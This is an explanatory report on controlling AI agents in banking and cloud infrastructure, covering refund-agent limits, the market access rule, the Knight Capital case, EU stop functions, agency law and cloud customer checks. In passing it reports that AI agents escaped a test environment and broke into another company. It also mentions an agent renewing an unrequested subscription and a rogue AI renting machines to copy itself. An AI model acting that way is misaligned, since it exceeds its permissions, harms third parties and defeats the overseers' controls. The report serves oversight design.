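Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine companies the UK has designated. AWS and Google sell access to Anthropic's models, so oversight could reach those models indirectly if regulators treated model access as a systemic service. Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but said the government may also need to designate specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

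The committee's point has some force because British financial firms already buy in much of the AI they depend on. A Bank of England and FCA survey found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, roughly those that matter most to the firm (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). More oversight will cost more, and the regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

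### A gap in the American guidance on models

American banks also have guidance on the models they use, whether they build or buy them. From 2011 the main document was the Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance recommends that a bank using a supplier's model learn how the model works, validate it or have an outside party do so, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The regulators expect the same principles to apply even if the supplier withholds its code, data or methods. They consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

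A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If the bank used an ordinary statistical model to score each complaint for fraud, the guidance would cover the score but not the refund agent that used it to pay out money, even though the agent could do more damage.

The bank must work out suitable controls for the agent under its own risk management. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that this leaves bankers to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves. The regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law, so a bank could learn what they expected only after something went wrong.

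The 2023 outsourcing guidance narrows the gap because it applies to almost every kind of business arrangement, including the purchase of an agent. It is less helpful if the bank downloads an open-weight model and builds the agent itself. The cloud provider is then an ordinary supplier, but the model's developer may have no business arrangement with the bank.

American policy on both subjects may change. In April the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In May the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) set out four trade groups' proposed changes to the rules on suppliers, known as third-party risk management (TPRM).

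### What the refund agent's bank would need

The general rules on suppliers become more demanding when the supplier's product is a model. A bank can check that a payment processor sent 35 euros to the right account, but to check a model it has to test how the model handles many different complaints, and repeat the test when the model changes.

The bank therefore needs access to each new version before the agent starts to use it. Suppose the bank keeps 500 old complaints whose correct outcomes it knows, 200 of them false. The current model pays 4 of the false complaints, and the new one pays 18. That difference is too large to be chance, so the bank should keep the old version or require a clerk's approval until it finds the cause. The bank can run this test with any developer that sells access to both versions, and it doesn't need the weights or the training data. The test can't show how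 the model would respond to a new kind of fraud.

The bank also needs notice of changes. In its published policy, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That should be long enough to test a replacement, though perhaps not to renegotiate a contract. The promise doesn't cover other changes that matter to a bank, such as the data-sharing terms that came with Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock. A better contract would also require notice of changes to safeguards, data retention and the companies that review prompts.

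Logs are easier to obtain, as long as the bank keeps its own. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days, so a customer who finds a mistake on a quarterly statement could complain after those logs are gone. Many companies overestimate what they can see. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported by Help Net Security, 84% claimed visibility into how AI reached their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took.

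The last requirement is a fallback. Cloud catalogues offer models from several developers, so the bank may be able to switch models without changing clouds. The replacement might treat the same complaints differently, so the bank should test the replacement on its 500 old cases too, before a switch is needed. This switch would not help if the cloud company failed or suspended the bank.

Human staff are the most independent fallback, but they are expensive. If the agent handled 2,000 complaints a week and a clerk took ten minutes over each, clerks would need about 333 hours a week to do the work, or nearly nine full-time jobs. The bank could keep fewer clerks and let a queue form, as long as it had decided in advance which customers could wait.

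### Weak bargaining power

Critics can fairly object that outsourcing rules put duties on the wrong party, the one with less bargaining power. A small bank can't make AWS or OpenAI rewrite their standard terms, yet it must answer to its regulator for whatever those terms fail to provide. The supplier could often fix the problem more cheaply than the bank, but it is responsible only for what it has promised.

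When American regulators consulted on the 2023 guidance, some commenters wanted a "safe harbor", meaning protection from criticism, for smaller banks that lacked the resources to examine their suppliers thoroughly. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC kept the guidance relevant to every bank but let each fit its checks to its size and risks. They advise a bank in a weak negotiating position to work out what the contract leaves uncovered and decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. If it can't, it should consider another supplier or do the work itself.

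They also suggest that banks negotiate as a group, which can make a precaution easier to demand and worth paying for. In the earlier example, retraining the model saved a bank $20,000 in expected losses once its clerk was in place, so the bank would not pay $25,000 for it. Two such banks would together save $40,000 from the same retraining and could split the $25,000 cost.

Mandatory terms also help because DORA's rules for critical or important functions apply to every EU bank, so a supplier that refused audit rights would lose that business from all of them. This pressure works best on suppliers that want banks as customers. It helps less with the refund agent if the bank has not classed refunds as a critical or important function.

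None of this fully answers the objection, because the rules still give the developer little reason to improve its model unless customers insist or pay. That is a stronger argument for giving developers duties of their own than for releasing the bank from responsibility, since the bank chose to use the agent and controls how much money it can move. If the developer refused every request for audits and notice, the bank could still set a refund limit of 50 euros in its own ledger. Four hundred false complaints could then cost it at most 20,000 euros, however badly the model performed.

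## Why rules for held assets do not fit systems that act

A refund limit in the bank's ledger restricts what an agent can do. Custody rules contain few such controls, because regulators wrote them for shares, bonds and cash, which do nothing on their own. Computer security often relies on the same assumption. Omar Khawaja, a security officer at the software company Databricks, notes in the Help Net Security article *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* that existing controls are designed for static assets, while the components of AI systems change constantly.

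### A bond and an agent

A bond that a custodian holds for a pension fund differs from the refund agent, which holds a credential that lets it pay out the bank's money.

| | Bond in custody | Refund agent with a credential |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts events | The issuer, or someone with authority over the account | The agent, in response to whoever writes to it |
| Who bears the harm | The owner | The bank, its customers or strangers |
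| Check against a ledger | Shows whether the bond is there | Shows what the agent paid, but not whether the bank owed it |
| Change in behaviour | None, because the terms are fixed | Possible with any update, new tool or unusual complaint |
| Growth of harm | Stops at the value of the bond | Continues until someone stops the agent |
| Return as a remedy | An identical bond makes the owner whole | Taking back the credential prevents further payments but recovers nothing |

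A custodian can guard a bond by checking who sends each instruction. That check is not enough for the refund agent, because any account holder can write a complaint that leads to a payment. A fraudster can therefore get money without stealing the credential, by writing a complaint that the agent accepts.

The ledger check is also less useful for an agent than for a custodian. An auditor can confirm that a custodian holds 1,000 bonds by asking the central depository. But the bank could match all 400 false refunds to its ledger to the cent and find nothing wrong, because every payment took place. To find the fraud, someone has to recheck the complaints. Checking a sample helps if many complaints are false, but if only 20 of 2,000 were false, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

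Timing also matters more for systems that act. An adviser's clients get a statement every quarter, and an accountant examines the assets once a year. An agent that paid out 35 euros every ten seconds would pay 12,600 euros in an hour and more than 300,000 in a day. The developer might also have replaced the model several times before the annual examination, so the accountant would be testing a different system from the one that caused the loss.

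Three custody duties still work for agents. Separation means giving the agent its own account and credential, so that nobody confuses its payments with those of other programs. Record-keeping means storing records where the agent can't alter them. Independent checking means someone other than the agent's supplier compares its decisions with the facts.

The other duties need replacing. Safekeeping has to be replaced by a limit on what the agent may do, quarterly statements by live monitoring, and the duty to return the asset by the authority to stop the agent. The closest custody rule to a limit on action is the EU depositary's duty to refuse a manager's improper instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) divides the task into four questions: who has the power to act, who can halt the system, who can show afterwards what it did, and who bears the cost. Custody rules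 provide good answers to the last two questions.

### The broker at the gate

Finance has separate rules for systems that act. Only members and subscribers can send orders to a stock exchange, so other investors trade through a broker. Some brokers let a customer's computers send orders under the broker's identifier. If the customer's program malfunctions, it can use up the broker's money and disturb the market before anyone has read any of its orders.

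In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, to control this risk. It applies to any broker with access to an exchange, including one that trades only for itself. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires two kinds of control.

Financial controls limit how much the broker can lose. They must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker overall, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is out of range or they seem to be duplicates. Regulatory controls block orders that would break a law or an exchange's rules, restrict the system to authorised people, and immediately report each trade to surveillance staff.

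The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with one narrow exception. If a customer is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better, the first broker may let it run specific regulatory controls under a written contract, after a thorough check. The first broker remains responsible for the whole system. According to National Law Review, the SEC's staff allow this delegation only when the customer is not trading for its own account.

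The financial controls have no such exception, because a customer that could raise its own credit limit would have no limit. Brokers may use another company's software for the checks but must control the settings. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, criticises firms that let a trading system set their financial thresholds or did not understand how a vendor's controls worked.

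A broker can't hand over the decision on how much a customer may risk. This is stricter than the outsourcing rules, which let a bank hand over almost any task as long as it remains answerable for it.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how this happened.

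Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once the child orders had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages, but one technician missed the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

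From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent its staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending child orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it still had to buy.

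Several controls could have limited the damage. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. Its monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting the router. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

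Investors with no connection to Knight also traded at prices distorted by the error. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of the trades during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first the SEC brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

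The rule had been in force for a year by then. In reviewing its compliance, Knight had confirmed that existing controls worked but had not considered what would happen if the router failed. Knight had checks at earlier stages, but none compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. For an agent, a prompt instruction to refund no more than 50 euros is an early check, and a limit in the ledger is a check at the exit.

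The case also shows the limits of relying on liability. The SEC's penalty was less than 3% of Knight's own loss, so the risk of such a loss already gave Knight a far stronger reason to install a cut-off than the risk of a penalty did. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when leftover test data cost it nearly $7.5 million, but it fixed that fault without looking for others like it. A rule that requires limits in advance is useful for companies that underestimate their own risks, though someone has to check that the limits exist.

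### Stop functions and outside access in the EU

EU law is more specific about how to stop an algorithm. The *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) on algorithmic trading requires each investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. To cancel selectively, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Cancelling orders can't reverse completed trades, so it would have helped Knight only if someone had done it early.

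The regulation therefore adds automatic limits. Firms must cap the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. If an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch the algorithm off until a designated employee switches it back on. Firms must also monitor trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of an event. The monitoring can be done by the trader in charge, the firm's risk managers or an independent risk control team, which must be able to challenge the trader.

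Some investment firms let clients trade under the firm's code, an arrangement called direct electronic access. The firm must check every client order against its own limits, which must be separate from the client's and which only the firm may change. It must be able to block a single client and stop that client's orders. If a client gives access to clients of its own, the firm must be able to tell those clients' orders apart, though it doesn't need to know who the clients are.

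*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have arrangements for their own controls before and after trades, for members' stop functions and for suspending access. An order from a client's algorithm may therefore pass through limits set by the client, the firm and the exchange.

In February 2026 ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, non-binding guidance that goes some way toward applying these rules to AI. The briefing notes that neither the main trading directive nor the 2016 regulation specifically addresses AI. It treats retraining a machine-learning component as a change that may require new tests, and warns that many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. It also says that a firm using a supplier's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's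 consent.

ESMA distinguishes "soft blocks", which a trader can override after a warning, from "hard blocks", which the trader can't override or avoid by splitting an order into smaller pieces. It also expects firms to compare the total of the child orders with the parent order, a check that Knight's router lacked.

### Who would be the broker for an agent?

A broker is a good gatekeeper because every order passes through it, and it can read and refuse any order before the trade happens. The cloud company, the agent platform provider and the owner of the system that receives the agent's requests could each try to screen those requests in the same way.

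A cloud company can read the output that requests 35 euros only if it also runs the model. Even then, it doesn't know how much the bank is prepared to lose, and its main power, suspending the bank's account, is too blunt for routine use. The cloud company is therefore a last resort when nobody else can or will stop the agent.

The agent platform is much closer to a broker. When the agent calls the refund tool, the platform can see the account and the amount and block the call. It could also copy the EU's automatic switch-off by disabling the tool after 20 refunds in an hour until a named employee turns it back on. Nancy Wang of 1Password argues in the same Help Net Security article that platforms should come with short-lived credentials, full logs and limits enforced while the agent runs, so that customers don't have to build them.

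A platform can block only the calls that pass through it. If a programmer has left a ledger's password in a file that an agent can read, the agent might reach the ledger without going through the platform. The platform also can't tell whether a bank has charged a fee twice.

Every refund has to go through the ledger, whatever route the agent takes. The bank could program the ledger to pay a refund for a double charge only if it finds two matching charges. This would block refunds for all 400 false complaints without anyone judging how honest they sound.

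Other refunds, such as a goodwill payment for poor service, have nothing to match. Suppose the 400 false complaints were for goodwill payments instead, at 35 euros each. The bank could cap these payments at a total of 500 euros a day for all accounts less than a month old. Only 14 payments a day would get through, so a week of fraud would cost at most 3,430 euros instead of 14,000. A soft block at 300 euros could alert a clerk before payments reached the cap. Some honest new customers would have to wait.

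For the refund agent, the bank is the best equivalent of the broker because it owns the receiving system, with the platform as a second gate. The bank should have exclusive control of the limit, so that neither the agent nor its supplier has permission to change it. The limit should also apply to each customer's total, because otherwise the agent could pay 100 euros as two refunds of 50.

The bank could still use an exception like the one in the market access rule. If a partner company had opened the accounts and checked the customers' identities, it might be better placed than the bank to screen for impostors. The bank could assign that screening to the partner by contract and remain responsible for the limit on money.

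The answer is different when an agent acts on another company's system. When a shopping agent buys from a retailer's website, the retailer can see a valid log-in but not what the shopper asked for. The retailer may also have commercial reasons to keep a competitor's agent out. In March 2026 a US court temporarily barred the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI company, from Amazon customers' accounts. The customers had asked the agent to shop there, but the court found that it also needed Amazon's permission. PYMNTS reports that the case went to an appeals court and that the ruling, if it stands, would give websites broad power to block such agents.

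In a case like this, the main spending limit belongs on the agent platform because it has the shopper's instructions. The retailer can add limits to protect its own site, as an exchange does. Zhang and Xu's proposed certification system would stop the retailer from using those limits to exclude agents that meet a shared standard.

### Where trading is a poor guide

Stock orders are unusually easy to check. Each one specifies a stock, a quantity, usually a price, and whether to buy or sell, so a computer can add up thousands of them and compare the total with a limit in dollars. An agent's actions have no common format. The agent might write an email, delete a folder or publish some code, and no single number describes how much harm each action could do.

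The refund agent is therefore a favourable example, because refunds are measured in euros. If the bank also let the agent answer letters, it might tell a customer that the bank will waive a fee on her mortgage. The message costs nothing to send, so a refund limit would not catch it, but the bank might have to honour the promise. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) mentions a similar case, in which Air Canada was liable after its customer-service chatbot promised a price that the airline did not want to offer.

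Desai and Riedl see a partial solution in application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. If the agent can reach the bank's systems only through an API, it can do only what the API offers. The bank could let it choose from a dozen approved letters and fill in the customer's name, so that its letters have a format software can check. But the agent would be less useful, because customers with unusual problems would need a person. The approach works less well for agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person does, because they may be able to do anything the screen allows.

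When an action has no price, a bank can still set limits based on how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. It might allow the agent to send 50 letters an hour and require a clerk's approval to close an account. These limits are cruder than a broker's, and they would not catch an agent that renewed a subscription nobody had asked it to renew, as in OpenAI's example, because a single purchase within the spending limit looks normal.

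Stopping an agent is also messier than cancelling an order, which leaves the investor where she was. An agent halted halfway may have told a customer that her refund is on its way without having paid it. EU trading rules require firms to plan how to shut down an algorithm in an orderly way and manage the positions it leaves behind. A bank that stops an agent would similarly need a list of unfinished cases and someone to complete them.

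An AI agent pursuing a goal may find a route around the gate, whereas a trading algorithm that reaches a limit does not normally look for another way to trade. OpenAI's agents found such a route in July 2026, when they escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A gate for agents therefore has to cover every route to what it protects, which is another reason to put it in the ledger.

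Finally, brokers are registered firms with capital, and a regulator inspects them, whereas anyone can run an agent platform. If a platform's limits were faulty, as Knight's were, there might be no regulator responsible for finding out before they failed.

### Agency law

The word "agent" suggests that the law already has rules for this situation. Agency law governs people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard American definition, under which both parties agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. The agent then owes the principal loyalty. Other rules set the limits of the agent's authority and protect third parties who deal with the agent.

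Software falls outside this definition. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American case law, says that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes this as the apparent consensus. The law treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", a phrase quoted by JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication. If the refund agent underpays a customer, the bank has underpaid her, just as it would have if it had used a faulty calculator.

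Several arguments support keeping this view. It gives the customer someone to complain to, and it stops the bank from claiming that the software exceeded its authority, an excuse employers can sometimes use about human agents. An AI agent can't pay damages or appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out, so blaming it would leave the customer with nothing. The bank also keeps a reason to limit what the software can do.

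The definition of a legal agent is another obstacle to treating software as one. A human agent agrees to the principal's control and has a reason to respect it because she could be dismissed or sued. Software cannot give that agreement, and these threats do not deter it. Desai and Riedl therefore prefer to use agency law to identify harms and engineering to prevent them. They find that current engineering practice leaves out one duty, loyalty, and want developers to train for it. For example, a shopping agent should not favour products that earn its supplier a commission.

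Critics of the instrument view are right to question who the "user" is. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts the simple legal picture, in which one principal instructs one agent, with an AI agent that has a model trainer, a model host and an agent developer as well as a user. A bank doesn't control a model as completely as a person controls a hammer, because the developer can change how the model responds to complaints without the bank doing anything. Assigning every act to the user doesn't determine which of these companies should have prevented it.

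Treating an agent as an instrument also causes problems under rules that depend on intent. Suppose a bank's agent misled customers to close complaints faster, and nobody at the bank wanted that. If the agent is an instrument like a calculator, it can't deceive anyone, so there might be no one with the intent to deceive. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay, whose work the law firm Jones Walker discusses, reply that courts infer intent from conduct and have never needed to look inside a mind to find it. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay call AI systems "phantom agents" because the systems work as agents in practice.

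Some scholars would go further and apply agency law to computers that people use as they would human agents. Others, whom Kolt also cites, think this would complicate the law for no benefit. Kolt suggests a possible compromise in which the case for applying agency law grows with the system's autonomy. CoSAI's levels of autonomy show how difficult this would be to apply, because the bank could change the refund agent's legal status by removing a clerk's approval step.

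For the refund agent, the instrument view works well between the bank and its customers. It does not need to determine what the companies owe one another. If a new version of the model accepted more false complaints, the bank would bear the loss first and could then recover as much of it as its contract with the developer allowed.

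## Duties of infrastructure providers: customer checks, records and shut-off

A cloud company is much better placed to notice a customer renting tens of thousands of chips for three months than to judge a 35-euro refund. Training one of the largest models takes that much computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use this position. It compares cloud companies with airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. The cloud companies' duties would add to those of model developers and would concern only customers with enough computing power to build or run the most capable models.

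### Four roles

Heim and colleagues give the infrastructure provider four roles.

| Role | What goes in | What the provider does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | The customer's model, code and data | Guards buildings, updates machines, separates customers and filters network traffic | Protection against most opportunistic attackers |
| Record keeper | Account, billing and machine-use data | Stores and organises the data | A history that investigators can consult after an incident |
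| Verifier | Identity documents, the customer's stated purpose and the provider's records | Compares what the customer says with what the records show | A confirmation, or a discrepancy to investigate |
| Enforcer | A confirmed violation or a government order | Slows, limits or ends the customer's access | A halted workload and, where the law requires it, a report |

Cloud companies already do much of the first two jobs. They secure their machines for commercial reasons and keep usage records for billing. However, Heim and colleagues think that ordinary security measures would almost certainly fail against state-backed hackers.

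Verifying what customers say about their computing use takes more work. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before they train a model above a certain size, and a customer rents enough chips for such a model but says it will train several small ones. The provider would check whether the chips' activity fits that explanation and, if it does not, ask questions or alert the regulator.

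Heim and colleagues keep enforcement separate from verification because either can happen without the other. A government might order a shut-off based on intelligence the provider never had, and a discrepancy found during verification might lead only to a request for more information. Reporting is also separate from record-keeping, since a provider could keep records for years and release them only in response to a warrant.

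A provider can close a customer's account, but Heim and colleagues think providers cannot currently block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If one of a developer's ten models were causing harm, the provider would have to ask the developer which machines were running it, or stop all ten.

### Customer checks borrowed from banking

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had already set out part of the verifier's role. "Know your customer" (KYC) rules require American banks to identify their customers, find out who really owns them, watch their accounts and report suspicious activity.

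Under the proposal, a cloud company would collect a large customer's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and the identities of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who exercise substantial control over the customer or hold at least 25% of it. It would tell the government about high-risk customers, such as those with unexplained funding or strong links to a country of concern. Egan and Heim add that the checks should confirm that the customer is a legitimate legal entity, to prevent a rogue AI system from renting machines to run copies of itself.

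Egan and Heim suggest applying the checks to customers that use at least as much computing as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models of 2023. GPT-4's training cost an estimated $50 million. The provider would set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off a customer that reached 100% without completing the checks. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less than the threshold and a handful use far more. A purchase of that size usually goes through a sales team anyway.

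The threshold would apply to a customer's total compute use, including failed attempts and experiments. According to Egan and Heim, this total can be two to four times what the final training run needs. A customer could therefore trigger the checks by training a model that needs only a quarter of the threshold compute.

The experience of banks is only partly encouraging. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Because banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called "structuring". Others hid behind shell companies. By 2022 American financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on compliance with rules against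 financial crime. Checks on a few dozen cloud customers would cost far less, but the cost would rise if regulators lowered the threshold for checks.

### What a provider can infer without reading content

To estimate how much computing a customer has used, a provider multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × time

The provider knows from its billing records how many chips a customer used and for how many hours, and the customer can hardly falsify those records. For the share of peak speed at which the chips ran, the provider can assume a typical value or estimate it from the chips' own counters, memory traffic and power draw.

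President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach it, if the chips achieved 34% of their peak speed. That estimate looks too high. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second for this kind of work, so about 38,000 chips would be enough, though few customers can rent even that many.

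The total is only an upper limit on the size of any one model, because the same chips could have trained twenty smaller models or answered questions from the public. To distinguish these uses, a provider can look at how the machines behave. In a large training run, thousands of closely linked chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. A model that serves the public receives requests and sends back answers, so it has more outside traffic, which rises and falls with demand.

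Many providers already collect such data to improve their services, according to six interviews Heim and colleagues held with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. One group of researchers has also used records of more than 3,000 workloads from a computing centre at MIT to train software that automatically told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy.

Heim and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to commercial clouds. The researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider screens 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are unreported training runs, with software that is wrong 5% of the time. It would probably catch nine or ten of the unreported runs, but it would also flag about 50 innocent customers, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false.

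An alarm should therefore start an inquiry. Heim and colleagues propose that customers declare what they intend to do, that software check the declaration against the machine data, and that staff follow up when the result is inconclusive.

Even a perfect classifier would miss much of what matters for safety. It could show that somebody had trained a large model but not what the model could do, whether anyone had tested it, or whether its training data included genetic sequences of viruses. The provider would need access to the customer's code or data to learn these things, and cloud companies generally promise not to look at either unless the law compels them or they need to keep the service running.

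### Splitting, disguise and encryption

A customer can avoid a threshold by splitting a training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult, because each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and the new model needs 10^27, the customer must use more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. Few companies have that much capacity to rent, and training across so many providers would be slow and awkward.

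The argument is weaker for smaller models. A customer that needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations can stay below the threshold by splitting the work between only two providers. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, so more of the models that worry regulators may fall into this range. Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly and raise or lower it as risks change, but lowering it would mean checking more customers.

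A customer could also train for a month with one provider and then move the half-finished model to another. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers track how fast a customer uses computing as well as the total. Providers would then notice a customer whose monthly rate, if kept up for a typical training run, would pass the threshold, even if the customer left early.

Providers would have to share information to catch a customer that uses several of them at once. American competition law may restrict this, though the authorities have accepted similar sharing about cyberattacks. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

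These measures fail if the customer gives a false identity. A shell company can hide its owner, and Heim and colleagues point to websites that claim to use AI to produce convincing fake identity documents. A customer can also disguise the work, for example by running the chips inefficiently so that training looks like something else. On a training run worth tens of millions of dollars, the waste may be too expensive, though a government that wanted a model badly enough might pay for it.

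Encrypted computing, also called confidential computing, hides a customer's work inside the same kind of protected hardware that can guard model weights. It prevents the provider from inspecting a suspicious workload, but the provider still knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long. The same hardware could also sign a statement that a model had passed a particular test, which the customer could show to a regulator without revealing the model. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use.

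### The law from 2024 to late 2026

On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*). A separate section covered reports on the training of large AI models. The proposal implemented two executive orders, Biden's 2023 order on AI and a 2021 order on cyberattacks (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements*, 2024).

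The proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme because it covered foreign customers of every size, including those that rented a single machine, but narrower because it covered no American customers. Under Biden's order, American developers would report their own large training runs, and nobody would check the reports against a cloud company's records.

The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them to the government. The threshold was a capacity of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size running at 34% of its peak speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 34 days. A cluster half that size could do so in about 68 days without having to be reported.

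*What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner, notes that Biden's order was later repealed. The Department of Commerce does not appear to have finalised the customer checks.

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have covered both American and foreign customers. Before a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether it planned to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records and be able to promptly shut down all the machines the customer was using to train or run its models. These duties closely match the roles of record keeper, verifier and enforcer. SB 53, the narrower AI safety law that California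 adopted in 2025, has no such duties for cluster operators.

Since then, American policy on cloud customers has mostly concerned China. The United States bans exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, did not regard cloud services as exports. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give the bureau power to regulate remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November.

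*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is an interim rule, so it took effect on 19 November while the public could still comment. It applies to data centres outside the United States that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Anyone who knowingly sends advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence.

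The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chips' computing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 34% of peak speed, that many chips would need about twelve years to reach the 10^26 operations in Biden's order. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than Heim and colleagues had in mind, but only those with links to the listed countries.

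Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must now ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the listed countries, and that data centres should check this themselves. The supplier must treat a data centre's refusal to answer as a warning sign. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that a data centre can also need a licence long after it has installed the chips, because a new customer can change what they are used for.

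BIS anticipated some evasion, so it adds together the capacity of data centres that share workloads and counts computing that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary. However, two unconnected data centres that each supplied the company with 11 million units would apparently both stay below the threshold.

The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, but not computing for systems that generate new content. A data centre can't tell the two apart from bills and chip-hours, so it will probably have to rely on what its customer declares and whatever it can learn from the machines' behaviour.

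The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate a computing service, given that BIS had asked Congress for a new law. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS nevertheless claims its 2023 rules already banned such services. Data centres that relied on BIS's earlier position could therefore face penalties for what they did before November.

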